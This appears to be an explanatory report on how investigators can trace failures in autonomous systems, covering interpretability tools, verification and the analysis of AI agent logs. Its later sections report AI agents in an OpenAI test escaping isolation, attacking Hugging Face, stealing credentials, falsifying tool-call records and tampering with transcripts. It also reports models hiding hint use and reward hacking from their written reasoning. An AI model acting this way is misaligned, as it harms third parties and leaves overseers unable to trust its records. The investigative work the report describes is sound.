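Analyst time is less of an obstacle. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours, plus time for validation. Each graph explains one output token, so graphs for all 100,000 tokens of a long agent run would take at least 100,000 hours. Twenty well-chosen tokens would take 20 to 40 hours before validation, which would fit within a year-long investigation. Investigators would also need access to the model's weights and a replacement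 model trained for it. Anthropic has released software that produces the graphs for popular models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but analyzing a manufacturer's private model would still require the manufacturer's cooperation.

### Concepts a model could put into words

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) announced a newer method, the *Jacobian lens*, which gives a much quicker reading but no diagram. It lists the words that a language model's activations at a given layer make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later.

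To build the lens, researchers measured how small changes at each layer affected the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activation vector h by its J estimates the vector's usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging helps separate concepts that the model could express in many contexts from those that matter only to the next word of one prompt.

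For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, and got the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

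The components that the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but they had a disproportionate effect. In a test with 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity representing each intermediate concept into the part that the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. When they prevented the rest from influencing the readable part, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

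The lens would be useful to an investigator with an agent's transcript because running it at every token takes little compute. It could show concepts that the agent's written reasoning omitted, and the investigator could then examine the most important moments with slower methods. But the lens lists only single tokens and does not show how concepts relate to one another. An investigator could not tell from a list containing "child", "car" and "stopped" whether the child or the car had stopped. Some of the lists make no sense even to the researchers.

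A more basic limit is that much of the model's processing bypasses these components. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. They suspect that harmful behaviour could also become automatic enough for the lens to miss it. Anthropic's researchers ran all these tests on the company's own models, so independent replication would strengthen the results considerably.

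### What could go into an accident report

Attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens come from work on language models, and neither transfers easily to a network that drives a car. For attribution graphs, engineers would have to train new sparse features on driving data and label them from images and sensor readings. The lens relies on the model's vocabulary. If a network's only outputs are steering and braking commands, the lens could show that the network was close to braking, but it could not identify the object responsible. Probes and activation patching are easier to transfer because they need only the network, its activations and suitable comparison scenes.

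None of these methods can yet establish the cause of an accident by itself. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are best used to choose which parts of the scene to change in a causal test. Investigators can use attribution graphs to choose which internal steps to test, as long as they treat a plausible graph as a hypothesis and check it by intervening on the deployed model.

Replacing activations inside a model could support a narrow finding. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB did not fully explain why Uber's classifier mislabelled Elaine Herzberg. If engineers still had the March 2018 software, they could run it on the crash's sensor data with the bicycle removed. If the label changed to "pedestrian", they could copy activations from that run into a run on the original data to find where in the network the bicycle had affected the label. A report could then state that replacing those activations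 corrected the label in, say, 96 of 100 runs. It should also give the result of replacing the same number of activations elsewhere in the network, because any large disturbance might change the label.

Investigators would have to repeat the experiment with other people, bicycles and lighting before saying that a bicycle generally causes this classifier to make errors. They should also let a second team reproduce the experiment from the preserved software, especially if the manufacturer's engineers ran the original.

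A negative result would be much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss a computation that matters for safety. If investigators find no sign that the model registered the child, they can report that they found none, but they cannot conclude that the model failed to register her.

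## Building systems whose steps can be read, and what it costs

If engineers choose a model whose steps a person can read from the start, they don't have to recover a network's steps after an accident. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for doing this wherever a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation simpler than the original model can't be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

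The usual objection is that readable models make more mistakes. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for data whose inputs already mean something, such as a person's age. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
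3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one error.

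Anyone can see from the list that a 20-year-old man with no record is predicted to be arrested, and that he would not be at 21. But the comparison with COMPAS provides little evidence about whether a more complex model would be more accurate, because Rudin thinks COMPAS is probably a fairly simple formula that its owner keeps secret. Matching its accuracy shows only that secrecy did not make it more accurate.

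Her work on electrical failures in New York City is more convincing. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed data errors and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions. Rudin suggests that such results are common because many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well. She calls this group of models the *Rashomon set*, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. That is a good reason to look for one, although the search can take a lot of computation and expert time.

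Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Even this would help accident investigators, because the report would show how much accuracy, if any, the company had gained by choosing an opaque model.

### Camera images and control

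In most of Rudin's examples, people had already chosen and named the inputs. A camera image, by contrast, contains millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech.

For images, Rudin recommends *prototype networks*. During training, the network selects parts of training photographs as typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports roughly the same accuracy as the original black-box networks. A person can check the addition, but the similarity scores come from ordinary network layers, so if the network gives a dark coat a low similarity to its pedestrian prototypes, the investigator still has to find out why.

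Research on control follows a similar pattern. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees to imitate neural networks, and the trees matched the networks at a version of the video game Pong and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. But the trees received meaningful quantities such as positions and speeds, so the results do not show that a readable model could drive from camera images.

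A network can lose a lot of accuracy when it has to work through a short list of named properties. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes networks trained to identify birds using 22 properties. A network restricted to those properties got 47.6% of species right, while one that could also use unnamed information got 73.3%.

### Is the lost accuracy worth it?

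In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that explanation should not take priority over accuracy in medicine and other fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood, because a less accurate model means missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Aspirin, for example, relieved pain for decades before anyone knew how.

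Driving is only partly such a field. Engineers understand the physics of stopping a car well, but nobody can write down how to recognise a person in an image. London's argument therefore supports an opaque pedestrian detector better than an opaque braking rule.

Accuracy can also mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients. Hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The error would have improved a model's score in tests on the same hospital records, but doctors could find and remove it in a readable model.

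In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) responds to London by also appealing to outcomes. In most high-risk settings a person makes the final decision, so a more accurate system helps only if people rely on it appropriately. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

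Buijsman adds that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it and to stop a mistake from recurring. But he acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve people's reliance on AI. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results once these problems are counted, outcomes are no longer a reason to prefer the explainable one.

An empty car like the one that hit Molly has no driver to overrule it, so much of the argument about oversight does not apply. The argument about correcting mistakes still holds, because the ability to find a fault after the first accident and repair it in every other car could be worth more than a small advantage in accuracy at release.

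### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The bird networks were *concept bottleneck models*, which split a decision into two readable stages. A version for driving would work as follows:

1. People label training images with concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "in the car's path", and with the correct decision.
2. One network learns to give each concept a score between 0 and 1.
3. A second network learns to make the decision from those scores alone.
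4. An engineer who thinks that a score is wrong can replace it and see whether the decision changes.

Step 4 changes a named intermediate value to test whether it affected the decision. If Molly's car gave "pedestrian" a score of 0.2, and raising that score to 1 made the car brake, the fault was in recognising the pedestrian. If the car still did not brake, recognising the pedestrian would not have been enough.

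This reasoning fails if a score carries more information than its name suggests, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose engineers train both networks together. The first might learn to score pedestrians at 0.97 when they are about to step into the road and 0.90 when they are standing still, and the second might learn to brake only above 0.95. Both scores appear to mean only that a pedestrian is very likely present. An investigator who changed 0.90 to 1 would think she had only corrected the car's confidence that a pedestrian was there, but the second network would respond as if the pedestrian were about to step into the road, and brake.

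In symbols, a concept leaks information about the decision when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the network's version of it, and Y is the correct decision. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about a different concept.

Accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with only the concepts least related to the task, which should leave a simple classifier doing poorly. If the classifier does better with the network's scores than with the true labels, the scores contain extra information.

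*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage. Scores of 0.90 and 0.97 then both become 1, and the hidden signal disappears. Rounding also removes any useful information for which the engineers had no concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues for allowing leakage but keeping it separate from the named concepts. The more accurate bird network had 500 unlabelled values alongside its 22 concepts. Training added an extra penalty for getting the species wrong even when given the true concept labels, which encouraged the network to use those labels.

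| Measure | Named concepts only | With 500 unlabelled values |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept accuracy (ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 50%) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Overlap of the five largest weights per species with those of a concepts-only network | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The last row suggests that both networks used the named concepts in much the same way. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.01. But 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, so the overlap doesn't measure how much the unlabelled values contributed to a particular decision.

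Espinosa Zarlenga reasonably says that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a concepts-only network with too few concepts can't fully explain the task either. But the difference of nearly 26 percentage points should concern an accident investigator, because many correct answers depended on unlabelled information and some wrong ones probably did too. Before blaming a named concept, the investigator should replace the unlabelled values with those from a similar scene and check whether the decision changes.

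### A rover that records its beliefs and plans

Another design limits neural networks to narrow jobs, such as recognising objects, and leaves the main decisions to explicit rules. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose this for a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. They have not yet built it. At its centre is a *belief-desire-intention agent*, a program that stores statements about the world, long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. A decision would proceed like this:

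1. Sensors detect something between waypoints A and B.
2. The agent converts the reading into a belief, "there is an obstacle on the way to B".
3. That belief triggers one of the plans that engineers wrote in advance, and the rover goes to waypoint C instead.
4. A separate component, the explainer, stores the reading, the belief, the plan and what triggered it.
5. If an operator asks why the rover went to C, the explainer follows these entries backwards and can show an image of the obstacle.

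The explainer can also answer questions about actions that the rover has not taken. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the agent tries the instruction without moving and reports that X is too close to a storage drum. An inspector could use this to test safety rules before anyone connects the software to a real rover.

The stored trace is faithful, as post-hoc explanations usually aren't, because it records the belief that triggered the plan. It depends on every part of the system sending its information to the central program. It is also only as good as step 2. If a neural network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the trace will correctly show that the rover turned away because it believed there was an obstacle, but not why the network made the mistake.

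Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, suggest taking explanations from the formal designs that engineers already use. Their example is a car at a crossing, controlled by a *timed automaton* (a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them). The car may enter only if it has the highest priority and its path is clear. If it waits, the condition that failed explains why. This saves engineers from building a separate model for explanations, but an explanation taken from the design may be wrong about the car if the running code departs from that design.

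### Readable parts inside driving software

Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that errors in modular software, such as Uber's in Tempe, are easier to trace, but they also pass from one part to the next and accumulate. In an end-to-end network, training adjusts every internal step to improve the driving itself, so the network may preserve details that a fixed list of objects would discard.

Developers can also train an end-to-end network to produce readable outputs, such as a map of nearby road users or a written reason. Atakishiyev and colleagues classify both as intrinsic rather than post-hoc explanations. But an output can come from inside the system without influencing what the system does.

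Suppose that a network first converts the camera image into a list of internal values, h. One branch uses h to calculate the braking command, and another uses h to list objects:

braking = f(h), objects = g(h)

The formula for braking does not use the object list, so an engineer could delete Molly from the list, or add ten cyclists, and the car would brake exactly as before. In a modular car, braking depends on the list, so deleting her could stop the car from braking. Engineers can therefore test whether later steps depend on an output by changing it and letting the computation continue.

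Some newer systems fall between these designs, keeping separate modules for perception and planning but training them together with planning as the goal. If the modules also pass unlabelled values to one another, the planner may use those values instead of the readable objects. This is the same problem as leakage in a concept bottleneck.

A written reason needs the same test. If the software writes "slowing for a pedestrian" after choosing to slow down, the sentence can't have caused that choice. If it writes the sentence first and uses it as an input, the sentence could have had an effect, but the network may have learned to ignore it. To find out, engineers can replace "pedestrian" with "red light" or remove the sentence, and see whether the car still slows.

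An output that merely accompanies the action can still be useful evidence, as a probe can. If the side branch listed a pedestrian three seconds before impact, the investigator can look into why the braking branch did not respond. If the list was empty, the braking branch might still have used information that the side branch missed.

### ACAS X and the limits of a readable table

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers wrote the rules of its predecessor, TCAS, by hand. For ACAS X, they specified how aircraft move and which outcomes to avoid, and a computer calculated the best response to each situation. The version for large drones, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

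The calculation works as follows:

1. Engineers describe an encounter by seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice. Dividing each into steps gives roughly 120 million situations.
2. They estimate how likely each situation is to lead to each other situation after each piece of advice.
3. They assign a very high cost to a near collision and smaller costs to alerts and changes of advice.
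4. The computer works backwards from the end of each encounter, calculating the expected cost of every choice.

The formula for step 4 is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the table entry for advice a in situation s, c is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The last term is the cost of the best advice in that next situation. In flight, the software looks up the entries and chooses the advice with the lowest cost. Because sensors are imprecise, it averages the entries over the situations the aircraft might be in.

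Suppose that a near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10:

| Advice | Cost of alert | Chance of near collision | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 200 |
| Turn left | 10 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Turn right | 10 | 0.3% | 40 |

The software advises a left turn. Anyone with the table can confirm that 20 is the lowest number, but the table contains only the last column. The number 20 combines every way the encounter might continue, so it does not show whether turning right was worse because of the other aircraft's speed, its angle or something else.

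Investigators could learn more by repeating the calculation with different assumptions. In this example, if the penalty for an alert were above 190, the software would give no advice. An alert, or its absence, may therefore result from a penalty that an engineer chose years earlier. Engineers could also keep separate totals for collisions and alerts, which would show which of them determined the advice. Accident investigators need the penalties and probabilities used to compute the table as well as the table.

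The ACAS Xu table contains about 600 million numbers, or 2.4 GB at 4 bytes each, which is a lot for aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to approximate the table and reported in 2018 that this reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. One research version has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. Each network has 13,305 weights and other settings, so all 45 need about 2.4 MB.

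Compression made the system harder to check and repair. Engineers can correct one entry in a table without affecting the others, but changing one weight in a network can alter its advice in many situations. The networks also only approximate the table, so their advice may differ from the table's where two choices have almost equal scores. The developers reduced this risk by training the networks with heavier penalties for errors that could change which advice scored best. If the developer had kept the original table, investigators could compare its advice with the network's after an accident. If the two differed, the compression was at fault.

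### What a proof can establish

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied a verification program called Reluplex to the ACAS Xu networks. Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Once the units that output zero are known, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of units that output zero, far too many to try, so Reluplex rules out large groups at once.

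Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never give "clear of conflict" as the preferred advice when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another property they tested did not hold. When the aircraft were well separated vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or given "clear of conflict", but the program found inputs for which the network did neither.

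A proof of this kind can rule out a network as the cause of an accident without explaining how the network works. Suppose a drone gives no warning before colliding with an aircraft straight ahead. If the recorded inputs were within the range the proof covers, the network as verified could not have given "clear of conflict" the best score. Investigators would then check whether the drone was running the same network and whether other software had changed or blocked the advice. If the inputs were outside that range, they would check whether the sensors had measured the encounter correctly. They would also have to consider rounding, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a real processor when two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores.

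Verification can also answer a counterfactual question more completely than repeated simulation, because a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, engineers might prove that changing the recorded distance by up to 50 metres would not have altered the advice. But the proof would not show which internal steps produced the advice, or whether the advice was sensible.

Proofs about explicit rules have a similar limit. Luckcuck and colleagues note that an existing tool can check the code that a belief-desire-intention agent will run. It could prove that the rover never chooses a waypoint it believes is too close to a drum, but the rover could still hit a drum if it was wrong about the drum's location.

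Camera networks are much harder to verify, partly because of their size and partly because the situations they must recognize are hard to define exactly. Engineers can easily express "another aircraft is ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody has an equally exact way to express "a child is crossing the road" in pixels. Engineers can prove that small changes to one photograph of Molly would not change the label, but the proof does not cover a different child, another street or the same street in the rain.

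## Investigating AI agents from their logs and written reasoning

An AI *agent* is a program that uses a model, usually a language model, to pursue a goal in a series of steps. At each step the model reads what has happened so far and writes a request, such as a database query. The software around the model, called *scaffolding*, passes the request to a *tool* and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The agent stops when it submits a result or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost.

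Suppose a hospital pharmacy tells an agent to reorder a drug. The agent queries the stock database, reads a supplier's catalogue and asks a second agent to compare prices. Forty steps later it orders 500 boxes of 100 tablets, although the wards needed 500 tablets. Replaying the model call that placed the order would explain little, because by then the model's input contained the number 500 with no unit. The investigator has to find where the unit disappeared, which could be in the database, the second agent or the scaffolding.

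### What an agent's log has to contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, including its instructions, its tools and the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the developer. The execution is the agent's loop, including every text the model wrote, every tool call and every result or error message. The outputs are the final result and, in a test, the grade and the basis for it.

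They warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because several parties supply the inputs. In the pharmacy, the hospital wrote the task, another firm may have built the scaffolding, and the model's developer may have added a system prompt. If the scaffolding shortened the database's reply from "500 tablets" to "500", an investigator would need both versions to find the fault.

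Outcomes alone can also mislead investigators. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of AI airline customer-service agents and found that errors and ambiguities in the test had caused it to understate one measure of the best agents' reliability by nearly 50%. Investigators should therefore check for faulty tools and instructions before blaming the model.

### Three places to look for a cause

Aviation investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to incidents involving AI agents, using three types of cause. *System factors*, such as the agent's training, system prompt and scaffolding, stay the same from one use to the next. *Contextual factors* are the circumstances of a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information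 available. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

To test these explanations, they ask for three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system together with access to it, and information about the tools. In the pharmacy, the same wrong order could have a cause in any of the three categories:

| Category | Possible cause of the wrong order | Evidence that could test it |
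|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding cut the unit from the database's reply | The scaffolding's code, and the reply before and after shortening |
| Contextual factor | The database never supplied a unit | The database's documentation and its original reply |
| Cognitive error | The model received the unit and overlooked it | The exact text the model received, its written reasoning and repeated runs |

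Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of an accident, but Ezell and colleagues regard them as consequences of the other two categories. An investigation that ends with "the agent overlooked the unit", like one that ends with "pilot error", doesn't explain why the error happened. The reason may lie in the agent's training.

System factors can be hard to establish, even for the developer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI suspected that several changes to training had together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. An outside investigator with only conversation logs could have documented the flattery but would have had little chance of finding its cause.

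### Written reasoning as testimony

Many language models work through a problem in text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have this text, which public databases of AI incidents usually lack because companies consider it sensitive. It can show how an agent interpreted its situation, which is often unclear from its actions. But a chain of thought may leave out what mattered most to the agent's decision.

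In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models used a hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint attributed the answer to a supposed expert, and another presented it as information obtained without authorisation. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint, after correcting for changes expected by chance. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

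Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, mentioned them 39% of the time. For hints involving the unauthorised information, the figures were 41% and 19%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in environments with a flaw that let the models earn full marks without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

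At such rates, an investigator can conclude very little when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model never mentions a hint it has not used, and she initially puts the probability that it used the hint at 50%. If models disclose the hints they use 25% of the time, finding no mention lowers that probability only to 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). If they disclosed them 99% of the time, it would fall to 1%.

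How often the use of a hint appears in a model's chain of thought depends on whether the model needs to write its reasoning down. A model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested harder hints that a model could use only by calculating, and the calculation then appeared in the chain of thought. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported similar results with complicated clues the same year.

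A chain of thought is therefore better evidence for accident investigators about a long plan than about a momentary lapse. An agent will probably write about a two-day search for a way around a restriction, but if it overlooks the word "tablets", it may write nothing about units.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. An investigator should ask whether the developer used chains of thought in training. Investigators should also not assume that findings about one model apply to its successor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

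Investigators can check parts of a chain of thought against other evidence. If an agent wrote that it was looking for a price, they can see whether its next query was about prices.

### The evidence from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a server that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

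OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in through ordinary security records. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity on its own systems. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. The name of OpenAI's server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

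OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. They had these materials:

| Material | Amount | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agents' message board | 1.2 million entries, forming more than 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
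| Transcripts, with full chains of thought | About 1,300, each covering one agent's run | No recorded times for individual actions, and some missing passages |
| Conversations with OpenAI researchers | Nine people | OpenAI was still investigating |
| The main model involved | No access | OpenAI had locked it away |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but the sample was not random and could be missing agents whose part in the incident nobody had yet recognised.

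Wijk and colleagues tested how complete the set of transcripts was by comparing it with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They found the transcripts for only three of those 15. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

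For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to an agent in the set. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But with one of the 100 messages untraced, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

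The larger set changed both the numbers and the findings. With it, the investigators could follow messages from writer to reader and work out how the agents had divided their work. During the same visit, they learned that some of the transcripts contained false entries.

### Searching transcripts that are too long to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. Reading all 1,300 transcripts at that length would take 130,000 hours, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI.

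*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people read some logs themselves before automating the analysis. The sample should include short and long runs, successes and failures, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut. To understand a particular event, reading about five exchanges before and after it can be more useful than reading the whole log.

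Researchers then build *scanners*, programs that look for a pattern in every log. The simplest scanners look for particular words. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know whether agents were doing badly on a cybersecurity test because they were refusing parts of it, so they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but people who read the logs found others that used none of those words. A scanner based on a language model can recognise a refusal by its meaning, although such scanners are better at detecting explicit signs than subtle ones.

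The acceptable kind of error depends on the question. For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues advise minimising missed cases, because people can quickly check a small number of false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,300 transcripts contain an event:

| Scanner setting | Real cases found | False alarms | Transcripts for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 26 (2% of the rest) | 34 |
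| Loose | 10 | 129 (10% of the rest) | 139 |

The loose setting is better here, even though it quadruples the checking, because investigators don't know in advance how many cases the strict setting missed. If they read 300 of the 1,266 transcripts that it did not flag, they would have only a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the two missed cases. A more efficient check is to plant transcripts that they know contain the event and count how many the scanner finds.

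For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, to search the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. The model gave an explanation for each passage it flagged and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators estimate that the computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

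The investigators could check some of this work against known facts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the AI readers estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test the method, the investigators hid known times and used it to estimate them. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster together, so the test gives little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that most estimates were good.

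Judgements about behaviour were harder to check. One search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a tool call. But it missed a case that the investigators knew about from other evidence, involving the agent that had started the message board, so the real number is probably higher. The share of agents that had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the definition, at 20% under a narrow one and about 50% in earlier estimates that used a looser one.

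The AI readers also made mistakes that a careful person probably would have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, the AI reader did not make the deception clear. A second AI reader suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem.

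GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but doubt that they would have detected any. It would have been useful to have another company's model check a sample of the same transcripts, if OpenAI had allowed it.

The two reports provide a limited check on each other, since METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's before publication. They agree on the main events but differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, whereas OpenAI reports 14. They may have been counting different things, but accident investigators who relied on the number would have to establish it from the original record.

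### What the agents were trying to do

An agent's *motive* here is the goal that best explains its actions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored, although stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive.

In ExploitGym, each agent had to obtain a secret piece of text by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the text. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct text without the flaw. They inferred from a paper about the test that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a program, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

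The agents' chains of thought and messages were essential to this finding. Someone who saw only their actions would have struggled to explain why the agents kept searching when they already had the answers.

To examine motives more closely, the investigators had AI readers analyse 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

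| Reason in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
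| To help other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail and acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution or for clues about the scoring. OpenAI emphasizes solutions more, reporting that agents expected Hugging Face to hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks.

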